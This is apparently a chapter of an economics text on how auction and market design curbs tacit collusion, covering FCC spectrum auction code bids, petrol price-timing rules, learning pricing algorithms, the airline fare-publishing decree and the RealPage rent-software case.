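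Noisier scoring does not always make collusion harder. Ortner and colleagues consider two identical firms, with engineers who correctly tell good proposals from standard ones with probability α. Suppose the firms could charge 40 above cost in a price-only auction, a good proposal costs 0.4 more to carry out than a standard one, and a firm must spend two units to transfer one to the other. If α is 0.75, scoring lowers the highest sustainable markup to about 36, according to their formula. Scoring does not lower the markup if α is 0.99, because a high mark is then almost proof that a firm cheated and the cartel rarely has to penalise an honest member. It also does not lower the markup if α is 0.52, because a good proposal then hardly improves a firm's chances of winning, which leaves little reason to cheat.

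A buyer who follows this approach has to keep proposals secret and let graders use their judgement, which also makes it easier for officials to favour a firm that bribes them. The ministry used committees of engineers whose names stayed secret during their terms. Ortner and colleagues warn that scoring could have the opposite effect where corruption is a bigger problem than collusion.

Scoring, unlike a price floor, lets firms offer very low prices. In December 2006, the ministry added a floor at around 75% of the reserve price. Ortner and colleagues attribute a rise in the average winning bid at the end of their data to this floor. Scoring had already brought bids down by then, so the floor probably blocked more low bids than it would have a few years earlier and had less collusion to weaken.

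## Bidding rules in United States spectrum auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned rights to use radio frequencies in the United States since 1994, mostly to mobile phone companies. In some early auctions, bidders openly punished rivals by bidding on licences that those rivals wanted. The FCC first removed certain kinds of bid, and later hid who was bidding.

### How bidders could punish each other

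The FCC's usual format is the simultaneous ascending auction, which sells many licences at once, each for a block of frequencies in a particular area. In each round, a company can bid on any licence it is eligible for if its bid exceeds the standing high bid by a minimum amount, typically 10%. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes without a new bid on any of them. Before 2008, the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names after each round.

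Salmon (2003), in *Preventing Collusion between Firms in Auctions*, gives a small example of how bidders can exploit this format. Suppose bidder A values each of two licences at $100, and bidder B values each at $80. If they compete, A wins both for about $80 each and gains $40, while B gains nothing. If they take one licence each for $1, A gains $99 and B gains $79. Either could bid $2 for the other licence, but its rival would then compete for both, and the prices would rise to $80.

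In the two-seller game from the first section, a deviator kept a month of extra profit before its rival could react. In this auction, a deviator keeps no extra profit because the bidding can't end until the rival has had a chance to respond, so the companies need almost no patience to sustain the arrangement. The threat to retaliate is also credible, since retaliating just means competing. If both companies instead submitted a single round of sealed bids, A could bid $1 on its own licence and $2 on B's, and B would find out too late to respond.

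With hundreds of licences and dozens of bidders, companies also need to tell each other which licences they want. The FCC forbids them to discuss their bids during an auction, so some of them communicated through their bids. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes an exchange from an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. USWest and McLeod were outbidding each other for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378 on the FCC's list. USWest then bid $313,378, a figure ending in Rochester's market number, for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid at $287,000.

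McLeod had to bid $345,000 to take Waterloo back. It also bid on Rochester again, so USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another licence that McLeod held. USWest's next bid on Rochester won the licence. Cramton and Schwartz use the term "code bid" for a bid that ends in a relevant market number. A retaliating bid is used to punish in the same way but does not end in a market number.

### Six bidders with two-fifths of the spectrum

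To find out how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids in the auction. Their program looked for a bidder that had just lost a high bid to a rival, was still pursuing that licence, and then displaced the rival in a market where it had recently shown no interest. The program flagged 559 bids after round 40. Cramton and Schwartz checked these by hand and discarded those that might have had another purpose. They looked for code bids throughout the auction.

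Cramton and Schwartz confirmed 37 bouts of punishment, some of which lasted several rounds and covered several markets. The punisher won the licence it wanted within five rounds in 12 of the 23 bouts with code bids, which included a market number, and in 7 of the 14 without. Adding the number therefore made almost no difference to the success rate, although they may have missed uncoded bids that worked immediately, because these are hard to tell from coincidence.

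Only six of the 153 bidders regularly used either method, but they won 476 of the 1,479 licences, covering about 40% of the spectrum by population. Each market had three licences, labelled D, E and F, with F reserved for smaller companies. The table shows average prices per resident of the area covered. The adjusted figures allow for differences between markets and, in the D and E blocks, for the unusually high prices that Sprint paid.

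| Licences | Six signalling bidders | Other bidders |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | $2.52 | $4.34 |
| D and E, adjusted | $3.06 | $4.41 |
| F | $1.67 | $1.65 |
| F, adjusted | $1.23 | $1.47 |

After adjustment, the six paid about 31% less for D and E licences and 16% less for F licences. (Cramton and Schwartz give 36% and 18%, apparently because they divide the difference by the average of the two prices.)

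It is hard to say how much of this discount came from punishment. Cramton and Schwartz estimated that the government lost only $12 million to $18 million on licences won through successful signalling, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Punishment also raised the prices of the licences used as targets, by about $5.5 million in total. The estimated loss may be too low, because companies mostly signalled when a rival was already driving up the price of a licence they wanted. Without signalling, those licences might have sold for more than similar ones elsewhere. The threat of punishment could also have discouraged competition for other licences without anyone having to carry it out. On the other hand, the six companies may have paid less because they were better at finding cheap licences. Cramton and Schwartz acknowledge that their evidence of signalling is circumstantial.

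### Taking away the codes

The FCC had trouble dealing with code bids under its existing rules. High Plains, a company, complained that Mercury had used them to warn it against bidding for a licence. According to Salmon, a former FCC economist, the government settled with Mercury for little more than a promise not to do it again. High Plains also tried to have Mercury's licences revoked, but a court ruled against it in 2002, partly because the FCC's rule against collusion had not specifically mentioned this kind of signalling.

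The FCC made code bids impossible by replacing the box in which bidders typed an amount with a fixed menu. It introduced the menu in Auction 16, which ran from October to December 1997, according to FCC records. If the high bid was $5,000 and the minimum increment was $500, a bidder could offer $5,500, $6,000 and so on, up to $9,500. The menu also prevented typing errors, which had led several bidders to add a zero and offer ten times what they intended.

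The FCC also limited withdrawals. A bidder could originally make a high bid and then withdraw it, which allowed the previous high bidder to recover the licence at its old price. Companies could use this to warn a rival without much risk of having to buy a licence they didn't want. But withdrawals also had a legitimate use. A company that needed five neighbouring licences could withdraw its bids on four if it lost the fifth, since the four might be worth very little on their own. The FCC therefore kept withdrawals but allowed each bidder to make them in only two rounds per auction. Salmon reports that this almost ended their use as signals.

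| Rule | What it took away | Type of limit | Could bidders still retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of bids | Coded amounts and very large increases | Actions | Yes, without a code |
| Withdrawals in only two rounds | Repeated warnings that could be taken back | Actions | Yes, at a greater risk of having to buy the licence |
| Anonymous bidding (from 2008) | Bidders' names and losing bids | Information | Yes, but they had to guess whom to punish |

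Both limits on actions left the punishment itself available. In Auction 18, for example, a bidder that needed one of three nationwide licences alternated between bidding on its preferred licence in one round and on all three in the next. Salmon interprets this as an offer to stop bidding on the other two if everyone else stopped bidding on the preferred one. The other bidders seem to have ignored the offer. The bidder eventually won its licence for $3.9 million, while the other two, which were identical, sold for $3.2 million and $3.0 million.

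An exchange in 2006 was more successful. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes how T-Mobile defended a licence for Hawaii in the AWS-1 auction.

1. T-Mobile had held the high bid on Hawaii since round 55, and Cavalier Wireless had held the high bid on Columbia, Missouri, since round 62.
2. Cavalier outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii.
3. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also outbid Cavalier in Columbia, where it had never bid before.
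4. In round 118, Cavalier took Columbia back. It never bid on Hawaii again, and T-Mobile never bid on Columbia again.

T-Mobile didn't need a code to understand Cavalier's bid on Hawaii because the timing made the bid's meaning clear enough. But it did need to know that Cavalier had made the bid and that Cavalier held Columbia, and it could get both facts from the published names.

Forbidding the bid on Columbia would have been difficult, because it was an ordinary bid of an allowed amount. The FCC could have barred companies from bidding late in the auction on areas where they had shown no earlier interest. But honest bidders also move to new areas when their first choice becomes too expensive, and simultaneous auctions are held partly to let them do so.

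### Hiding the names

The FCC had considered anonymous bidding for the 2006 auction. The Department of Justice supported a proposal to publish only the leading bids, because it expected this to reduce opportunities for tacit collusion. The FCC decided to keep bidders' names public if competition looked strong enough. Each bidder's deposit limited how much spectrum it could bid on, and the FCC would publish names if these limits added up to at least three times the spectrum for sale. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public and T-Mobile could see who had outbid it.

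For its 2008 auction of frequencies around 700 MHz, the FCC required anonymous bidding regardless of how much competition it expected. The FCC's *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007) states that the purpose was to reduce anti-competitive bidding, including attempts to keep out new competitors. The FCC still told each applicant who else had applied for licences in the same areas, so a bidder knew which companies might have outbid it but not which one had.

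### Four auctions compared

Bajari and Yeo compared bidding in four auctions held under different rules. They counted jump bids, which exceed the minimum acceptable bid by more than 5% and can be used to intimidate rivals. For the last two auctions, they also counted episodes of apparent retaliation. The table gives their strictest count.

| Auction | Bids on the menu | Names public? | Jump bids | Bouts of retaliation |
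|---|---|---|---|---|
| C Block, 1995–96 | No menu | Yes | 1,193 of 27,763 (4.3%) | Not counted |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | 9 | Yes | 203 of 19,798 (1.0%) | Not counted |
| AWS-1, 2006 | 9 | Yes | 186 of 16,197 (1.1%) | 38 |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | 1 for most licences | No | 10 of 36,418 (0.03%) | 17 |

Jump bids nearly disappeared in 2008, but this is weak evidence about collusion because most licences had only one permitted bid. The earlier fall is stronger evidence because bidders in Auction 35 and AWS-1 could still raise a price by 80% or 90% at once, yet few made even small jumps.

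Under the strict definition, the number of bouts of retaliation fell by more than half between 2006 and 2008, although bidders made more than twice as many bids in 2008. The rate fell from about 23 to 5 bouts per 10,000 bids. Under the loosest definition, the number of bouts fell only from 317 to 275.

The 17 bouts in 2008 also suggest how often the method counts coincidences as retaliation. Bidders in that auction couldn't see who had outbid them, so most of these bouts were probably accidents or guesses. If accidents were equally common per bid in 2006, they would explain about 8 of that year's 38 bouts. The rest could be real retaliation, but accidents might have been more common in 2006 for other reasons, such as which licences were on sale.

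A third measure tests whether bidders responded sensibly to prices. If a company switches from one set of licences to another, the new set should not have become more expensive relative to the old one since the previous round. In the C Block auction, a significant share of bidders broke this rule in nearly every round until about the middle of the auction. In the 2008 auction, violations were rare after round 33. However, the test can miss retaliation, such as T-Mobile's bid on Columbia, which would pass on its own because the price there hadn't changed since the previous round.

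Bajari and Yeo warn that their comparison is descriptive and can't show that the new rules reduced collusion. The C Block auction was reserved for small companies and had no minimum opening bids, while the 2008 auction included much larger firms and set substantial minimums. The 2008 auction also allowed bids on packages of licences and had a much shorter menu, so other rules changed along with anonymity. Price floors in Japan provided a cleaner test because some cities introduced them while similar cities did not. Bajari and Yeo also say that bidders may have found subtler ways to collude, or that there may have been no collusion in any of the auctions and their measures may be poor.

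### What honest bidders lose

Some bidders objected to anonymity. MetroPCS and others argued that it would hurt small firms, which use the identities of rival bidders to reassure their financiers about what a licence is worth. A lender may be more willing to support a $10 million bid if an experienced national carrier has just offered $9 million. Alltel asked the FCC to publish at least the changes in each bidder's eligibility, meaning how much spectrum it could still bid on. Cramton and Schwartz had earlier suggested anonymous bidding as a remedy for collusion, but Cramton argued on behalf of AT&T that it would make the auction less efficient. Verizon, Google and a coalition of public interest groups supported the FCC.

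Salmon explains how showing bidders' names can help licences go to the companies that value them most. How much a Boston licence is worth to a company may depend on who wins New York, for example because the company wants a neighbour with compatible technology so that their customers can use both networks. If it can't see who is winning New York, it may bid too much or too little for Boston. Salmon calls this use of names "good collusion", and in 2003 the FCC still thought its benefits outweighed the risk of bad collusion.

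By 2006, the FCC was less convinced. The trade publication RCR Wireless quoted its reply that bidders had much more evidence of licences' value than in the first auctions, because the market had developed and many licences had been sold. Bidders would still see the winning amounts and the number of bids on each licence. The FCC also expected newer technology to make compatibility less important. These reasons do not fully resolve the small firms' concern, since a lender might still trust a named carrier's bid more than an anonymous one.

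A sealed final round would prevent retaliation more directly, because nobody could respond to a deviation in that round. Salmon gives two reasons why this suits the FCC poorly. If bidders know when the last round will come, they can hide their interests until then by bidding on licences they don't want, so the earlier rounds reveal little about what licences are worth. If the timing of the sealed round instead depends on how much competition remains, the auctioneer needs a rule for when to start it, which is hard to write for hundreds of different licences.

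The FCC continued to limit information in later auctions. According to an FCC notice, it did so in Auction 97 in 2014 and kept the simultaneous format. *Summary of Competitive Bidding Procedures*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the FCC's plans for Auctions 101 and 102. For Auction 102, the FCC proposed to publish the price, supply and total demand for each category of licence in each area after every round, so that bidders could see how strong the competition was without learning whom to punish.

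## Limits on how often petrol stations may change prices

Petrol stations display their prices on large signs, so they quickly notice when a neighbour undercuts them. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that German stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day before a reform in 2026, which let them respond to a price cut almost at once. Western Australia, Austria and Germany now let stations charge any price but limit when they may change it. Governments have mostly defended these rules as helping drivers compare prices, but the rules also affect how quickly stations can punish each other for undercutting.

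### How much a day's delay matters

In the first section, a two-month price freeze raised the two sellers' critical discount factor from 0.5 to 0.71, because a seller that undercut its rival kept the gain for longer before the rival could respond. But those sellers were very impatient. If they discounted the future at 5% a year and threatened a permanent price war, a freeze would have to last about 14 years to end their collusion, so a delay of one day would make almost no difference.

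The delay matters more if price wars are short. Suppose each seller earns 10 an hour when both charge the high price, 16 when it undercuts the other, 1 when the other undercuts it, and 4 in a price war. If the rival can respond after an hour, the seller that undercuts gains 6, and a price war of slightly more than an hour would deter it. If the rival has to wait a day, the seller gains 144, and the price war has to last more than a day. The delay should therefore weaken collusion among firms that cannot keep up a long price war.

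A timing rule also makes a price increase more expensive for the seller that leads it, but more convincing to its rival. When both charge the low price, a seller that raises its price alone earns 1 an hour instead of 4. Without a timing rule, it can withdraw the increase within minutes, so its rival may wait to see whether the increase will last. If the rule holds it to the high price for a day, it gives up 72, but the rival can see that it will bear the loss. Once the rival follows, each earns 6 an hour more than before, and the leader recovers its loss in 12 hours.

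### Western Australia's 24-hour rule

Western Australia's rule is part of a price transparency programme called Fuelwatch, which the state government introduced on 3 January 2001. Every station must submit its prices for the next day by 2 p.m., start charging them at 6 a.m. and keep them for 24 hours. The government publishes the next day's prices online from 2:30 p.m. If a station submits a price cut on Monday, its rivals find out too late to change their prices for Tuesday and can't respond until Wednesday morning. The deviating station therefore keeps its advantage for a full day.

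*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) analysed 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations in Perth between January 2001 and January 2015. Prices moved in cycles. A typical station raised its price by about 11 cents a litre in one day, then cut it by a little over a cent a day until the next jump. Before April 2009, the jumps fell on different days of the week, and the average cycle length varied between 7 and 35 days. By 2012, the large retailers nearly always raised their prices on Thursdays, and most of their stations cut them by exactly 2 cents a day for the rest of the week.

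BP, which ran 22% of the stations, led the change. In April 2009, after an oil price shock disrupted the cycle, BP began raising prices at all its stations every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex started waiting until Friday, and the others copied it. BP's prices were then 10% to 15% above its rivals' for two days of every week. BP kept to Wednesdays for four months despite this, then also switched to Fridays in December. Without BP leading, the cycle became unstable, and BP and Caltex fought a price war in December and January.

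BP's withdrawal can be seen as a punishment, although Byrne and de Roos don't describe it that way. Caltex had been winning customers while BP waited for it to raise its prices, and it lost this advantage once BP stopped raising prices first. A timing rule cannot prevent this kind of punishment, because the leader can carry it out just by not raising its prices before the others.

In March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The following week, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised theirs on Thursday, and BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with only some of its stations. It then occasionally tested whether the others still needed a leader. In the first test, about ten weeks later, Caltex raised its prices on Thursday without a signal, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. In later tests, Coles and Woolworths no longer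 waited, and BP stopped leading in August 2012.

BP also used its Wednesday prices to show its rivals how much to charge. In at least 90% of weeks, each large rival's median price on Thursday was the same as BP's on Wednesday. BP gradually raised its Wednesday margin over the wholesale price from 14.2 to 17 cents a litre.

The average retail margin in Perth was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were also rising in other Australian cities. Compared with those cities, Perth's margin rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64%. The estimate depends mostly on how many earlier years Byrne and de Roos included.

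A one-day delay clearly did not make punishment too weak to sustain high prices. Commenting on an earlier draft of *Learning to coordinate*, Rahman (2016) listed the threat of price wars among the ways the retailers coordinated. It is harder to say whether the rule helped the retailers. It had been in force for nine years when margins rose, so it wasn't enough by itself to raise them, and the price data begin on the day it took effect, so they don't show how stations behaved without it. Byrne and de Roos also can't rule out that the firms talked to each other.

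In a 2009 paper, Zhongmin Wang compared Perth's prices before and after the rule. He found that the large retailers seemed to choose at random when to lead an increase, and emphasised the importance of commitment in tacit collusion. A comparison with Melbourne, which had no such rule, also suggests that the rule helped retailers coordinate. Melbourne's retailers moved to a more profitable pricing pattern too, but spent almost five years in dispute over it. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne thinks Perth's retailers agreed faster because the daily limit meant they had no advantage to bargain over from timing price changes within the day.

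Fuelwatch also publishes every station's prices, which makes deviations easy to detect, and the Perth data can't separate the effect of publication from the effect of the timing rule. Germany has published petrol prices since 2013, for most of that time without limiting when stations could change them. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) cites research that found publication made the German market more competitive. If so, publication alone may not explain what happened in Perth, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

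### Rules that limit only price increases

Austria and Germany let stations cut their prices at any time but raise them only at noon. Stations punish each other by cutting prices, so this rule does not slow punishment. The table compares the rule with Western Australia's and with a hypothetical rule that limits only cuts.

| Rule | If a station undercuts | If a station raises its price |
|---|---|---|
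| No timing rule | Rivals can match it at once | It can withdraw the increase at once |
| All changes once a day (Western Australia) | Rivals can match it the next day | It has to keep the increase for a day |
| Increases only at noon (Austria, Germany) | Rivals can match it at once, but nobody can return to the high price before noon | It can withdraw the increase at once, but rivals that didn't raise at noon must wait a day to follow |
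| Cuts only at noon (hypothetical) | Rivals have to wait until the next noon | It has to keep the increase until noon, but rivals can follow at once |

The noon rule may even strengthen punishment. Suppose one of the two sellers undercuts at 1 p.m. and its rival matches the cut at 2 p.m. The deviator gains 6 in that hour. But neither seller can raise its price again until the next noon, so the deviator then loses 6 an hour for 22 hours, or 132 in total. Without the rule, the sellers could end the price war much sooner. The rival loses as much as the deviator, which might make it hesitate to match the cut. But it still has good reason to match if it expects to lose most of its customers otherwise.

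Undercutting in the late morning is much safer, because everyone can raise prices again at noon. This would fit the daily pattern that Jung and colleagues found in Germany, where prices peak at noon and are lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon. But ordinary competition could produce the same pattern, since competing stations also cut their prices gradually and can raise them only once a day.

A rule that limited only cuts would slow punishment more, but it would also stop stations from passing on lower costs quickly. It would also let a price leader commit strongly to an increase, because the leader could not withdraw it before noon, while rivals could follow within minutes.

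### What happened in Austria and Germany

Austria introduced its noon rule in 2011, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) uses price data from 2005 to 2018 and reports an initial price reduction in Austria. Jung and colleagues cite two other evaluations and describe the evidence as inconclusive, with no clear effect on average prices.

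Martin Obradovits showed in a 2014 model how such a rule could harm drivers. Two stations sell in two periods, and the rule stops them from raising their prices in the second. They respond by charging more in the first period and less in the second, but their expected total profit stays the same. Drivers as a group are worse off because waiting for the lower price inconveniences some of them. The stations in this model don't collude, so a price rise at noon is not by itself evidence of collusion.

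Germany adopted the noon rule on 1 April 2026, after the war in Iran had driven up fuel prices. Jung and colleagues compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after that date. They calculated each margin by subtracting taxes, fees and the wholesale price from the pump price. Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on which holiday and weekday effects they allowed for. Diesel margins rose by 2.3 to 3.1 cents, but they had been so volatile that the increase was not statistically significant.

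The rule took effect everywhere in Germany at once, so the study had no comparison group. Its estimate assumes that petrol margins would otherwise have continued on their earlier path, which is a strong assumption during an oil crisis. The increase was largest in the first week, at around 8 cents, but Easter may have contributed to it.

AFP's *Kartellamt* (2026) reports that Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, also objected that the study measured prices but not how much fuel people bought at each price, and that many drivers may have learned to fill up before noon. But the study's hourly estimates suggest that this would not have saved them much compared with before the rule. The change in petrol margins was about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. than at midnight, and about 4 cents higher at noon than at midnight. If the midnight margin rose by roughly the average of 6 cents, the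 7 a.m. margin was still about a cent higher than before the rule, so early customers would have avoided most of the increase but not paid less than they used to at that hour.

It isn't clear whether collusion contributed to the higher margins. A station that can't raise its price again until the next day has reason to set a high price at noon in case its costs go up, and to be slow to lower it. The motoring association ADAC warned of this before the rule took effect, according to MobilityEnergy's *'Pumpers' profit margin increased'* (2026). But the rule also gives every station the same moment to raise prices, which would make coordination easier, much as Thursdays did in Perth. Margins rose most at small and independent stations, and by about 0.8 cents less at the largest chains, which Jung and colleagues think were more worried about attracting regulators' attention. Yet about two-thirds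 of the independent stations surveyed by their trade association wanted to abolish the rule, Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* reported in August.

Many stations also broke the rule, at least technically. Authorities in the state of Schleswig-Holstein counted 28,000 suspicious price changes between April and August, about 93% of them within half an hour of noon, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch keine Verfahren wegen 12-Uhr-Regel im Norden* (2026). Slow systems could explain many of these. Fines can reach €100,000, but by early November the state had not started any proceedings.

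The federal government's first assessment was that fuel had probably not become cheaper but that prices were steadier over the day, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. In September, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, considered whether to abolish the rule, as ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported. It was still in force in late November, according to dpa-AFX's *Hessen verfolgt gut 10.000 Verdachtsfälle bei 12-Uhr-Tankregel* (2026). By then, the economy ministry had drafted a plan to cap prices at a regional wholesale price plus a fixed margin of 15 to 20 cents and value-added tax. The cap would stop stations from charging very high prices at noon, but their prices might converge on it, as American credit card lenders' rates did under interest rate caps.

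### When one seller can reprice faster

The Australian rule puts every station on the same schedule, but online sellers often update their prices at very different speeds. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who proposed the ban on algorithms that react to competitors' prices discussed earlier, have also studied this difference in speed, which can raise prices even without collusion. For example, suppose two sellers compete in the market from the section on algorithms without threats, where a seller's sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's, and the competitive price is 1.56. One seller sets its price each morning, and the other sees it and immediately chooses its own most profitable price.

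The slow seller knows that if it charges a little more, the fast seller will too. It therefore charges 1.63, and the fast seller charges 1.58. Both prices are above the competitive level, and both sellers earn more than under competition, though the fast seller gains more. Neither has made a threat, and neither could earn more that day by choosing another price.

The fast seller can gain much more if it can commit to a pricing program. Suppose the two sellers from the first section play once a day, and the fast seller's program copies the price the slow seller sets in the morning. The slow seller then earns 10 from charging the high price and 4 from charging the low one. It chooses the high price even if it cares only about that day's profit, so the arrangement holds at any discount factor.

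The program could also copy the high price for only 40% of the day and undercut it for the rest. The slow seller would then earn 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 from charging the high price, still more than 4, while the fast seller would earn 13.6. Brown and MacKay call this kind of pressure coercion. It works only if the slow seller believes the program will stay in place, because once the slow seller has set a high price, the fast seller would earn the most that day by undercutting it the whole time.

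Besides limiting reactions to rivals' prices, Brown and MacKay have proposed limiting how often sellers may reprice. If both sellers had to set their prices once a day at the same time, the slow seller could undercut its rival and keep the gain until the next day, so the coercion described above would no longer work on a seller that cares only about that day's profit. More patient sellers could still collude by threatening a price war, and a common schedule could help them coordinate increases, as it seems to have done in Perth. Limiting the fast seller alone would avoid this only if the two schedules still differed, and then one seller would still be responding to the other.

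### Programs that update at different times

Conjeaud and colleagues tested in August 2026 what happens when learning programs change their prices at different moments. They used Q-learning programs in the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, whose programs always updated simultaneously. In the new experiment, each program updated at random times, and whenever one did, the other joined it with probability q. At q = 1 they always updated together, and at q = 0 they updated independently. Each program made a million updates on average at every value of q, so varying q changed only how often the updates coincided.

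| What a program could condition its price on | Independent updates (q = 0) | Simultaneous updates (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Close to competition | Collusion when programs explored little |
| Both its own last price and its rival's average price since then | Little sign of learned punishment; collusion index barely above that of random pricing | High collusion index and learned punishment |
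| Both its own last price and its rival's current price | High collusion index and learned punishment | High collusion index and learned punishment |

Programs that saw no past prices could reach high prices only by switching to them at about the same time. If both charge a low price for long enough, each program's estimate of what it earns from that price falls below its estimate for the high price. Programs that update together then switch together, and the resulting profits reinforce the high price. If they update separately, the first to switch earns little because its rival still charges the low price, and it soon switches back. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this by letting two programs learn with simultaneous updates and then making the updates independent. The programs stopped returning to the high price and charged the low price most of the time.

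To detect punishment in the other two conditions, they forced one program to cut its price and compared the reactions with those of untrained programs. A program that saw its rival's current price learned to punish price cuts even when the updates were independent. If it saw only an average, its reactions at q = 0 were hard to distinguish from those of an untrained program.

Prices in that condition were probably still far from competitive. In this market, even random prices give a collusion index above 40%, so buyers still overpay although the programs have not learned to punish each other. As with CURB's penalty on retaliation, removing punishment was not enough to make the programs compete.

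Conjeaud and colleagues regard their results as another argument against Fuelwatch, which combines simultaneous updates with published prices. Their simulated programs are much simpler than a petrol retailer, and they did not test slower updates, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of a daily limit itself. They suggest that regulators add random variation to update times, which would be easier on an online platform, where sellers' price changes already pass through the operator's system. The operator could also give sellers averages of their rivals' past prices instead of current ones. This would be difficult with petrol, because drivers need current prices, and a station can see them too, on the same website or on the sign across the road.

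## Court settlements and laws that ban functions of pricing software

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which U.S. airlines jointly owned, ran a system that collected fares from nearly every domestic carrier at least once every working day and sent them to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. ATP could control what each airline saw of the others' prices. In December 1992, the Department of Justice sued ATP and eight airlines, alleging that they used the system to fix prices. United and USAir settled immediately. In 1994, ATP and the other six airlines, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to a court decree that removed several of the system's functions for ten years.

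### How airlines threatened each other with footnotes

An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, when it would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it would end. The system stored these dates in footnotes, each with a short code such as "A" or "32". Travel agents' screens didn't show the codes, but the airlines' programs used them to find connections between fares on different routes.

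The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) explains how the airlines allegedly negotiated fare increases. One airline filed higher fares with a first ticket date in the future. Nobody could buy tickets at those fares yet, so the airline lost no customers by proposing them. Its rivals accepted by filing the same fares with the same date, or made a counterproposal by filing different ones. If they needed more time, they postponed the date. The Department identified more than 50 agreements to raise fares or end discounts. Its economic expert studied 29 of the 400 markets that one agreement affected, and estimated that passengers there overpaid by at least $11 million.

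The airlines used the same tools to punish discounts. The Department of Justice gives an example from April 1989:

1. American offered discount fares on a few daily flights between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago.
2. Delta offered the discount on all its flights on that route, because demand for them was low.
3. American did the same, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the discount again for just two flights, with a first ticket date in the future, to show Delta what it wanted.
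4. American filed equally low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and last ticket date.
5. Delta limited its Dallas–Chicago discount to two flights, and American withdrew its Dallas–Atlanta fares early.

A Delta employee called the Dallas–Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

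American could have cut its Dallas–Atlanta fares without the footnote, but other airlines might then have mistaken the punishment for cheating and punished American in turn. To use invented numbers, suppose a punishment costs an airline 2 in lost revenue, and getting the discounter to back down is worth 6. If everyone understands the reason for the cut, the punisher gains 4. If there is a 25% chance that a third airline misunderstands and starts a price war that costs the punisher 20, the expected gain becomes 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, and the punisher is better off tolerating the discount. Removing the footnote can therefore weaken a punishment without forbidding it.

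### A decree against messages

The decree banned first ticket dates, so airlines could file only fares that were already on sale. It also banned duplicate or empty footnotes, which served only to link fares, and fare codes with hidden messages, such as a rival's initials. ATP could no longer show airlines fare changes before sending those changes to the reservation systems.

Last ticket dates had a legitimate use, since passengers may want to know when a sale ends. The decree still allowed them for sales that an airline advertised to the public, and let other airlines match those sales. Passengers probably lost little from the other restrictions, because ticket dates had been wrong 54% of the time, according to the Department of Justice.

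The decree did not ban retaliation. In January 1994, American's lawyer asked the Department about a hypothetical case in which airline A offers a $101 fare on a route that matters to airline B. B matches it and also offers $101 on a route that matters to A. B withdraws both fares after a day, and A withdraws its own the next day. The case is nearly the same as American's response to Delta, but without the footnotes. The Department replied that the decree allowed this pricing because passengers could buy the fares, and that it had no present intention to challenge such pricing under the antitrust laws.

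The same letter still allowed airlines to propose increases, but made doing so riskier. An airline could raise its fares on Friday and withdraw the increase on Sunday if its rivals hadn't followed, but for at least a day it would risk losing customers to cheaper airlines. BP took a similar risk each Wednesday in Perth, and its rivals still learned to follow. Airlines could also limit these losses by raising fares on a day when few people buy tickets.

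The economist Amalia Miller found in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010) that fares fell during the government's investigation but rose after the settlement. The airlines may have found other ways to coordinate, as the January letter would have allowed, or they may have kept fares low only while the government was watching. Demand and costs also changed a lot in those years, so it is hard to attribute the fall or the rise to the loss of particular functions.

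### RealPage and its landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises three allegations. The first is that landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential data about leases, renewals and occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. The second is that landlords aligned their pricing by agreeing to use the software as RealPage had designed it. The third is that RealPage monopolised the market for such software, because other providers could not compete without collecting similar data.

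Sivachandran and Paleja present RealPage as software that learned cartel-like behavior from profit signals, without an explicit agreement to fix prices. The Department's summary is instead about agreements and shared data, and doesn't mention landlords punishing each other. A method like CURB, which trains programs not to retaliate, would therefore not have addressed the complaint.

The software's price floor worked like an action restriction. The complaint alleged that the software used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and ceiling for each property. It never recommended a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. Such a floor rules out both deep price wars and undercutting below that level, so rents can stay high without any threat of a price war. It is weaker than a legal minimum price because landlords could reject a recommendation.

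The settlement requires the limits to be symmetrical. If the floor is $1,500 and the ceiling is $2,000, a landlord who lets the software exceed the ceiling by 5%, to $2,100, must also let it go 5% below the floor, to $1,425. Each landlord chooses the percentage, and RealPage can't calculate the floor or ceiling from competitors' confidential data.

Other restrictions depend on whether RealPage is building a model or a landlord is using it.

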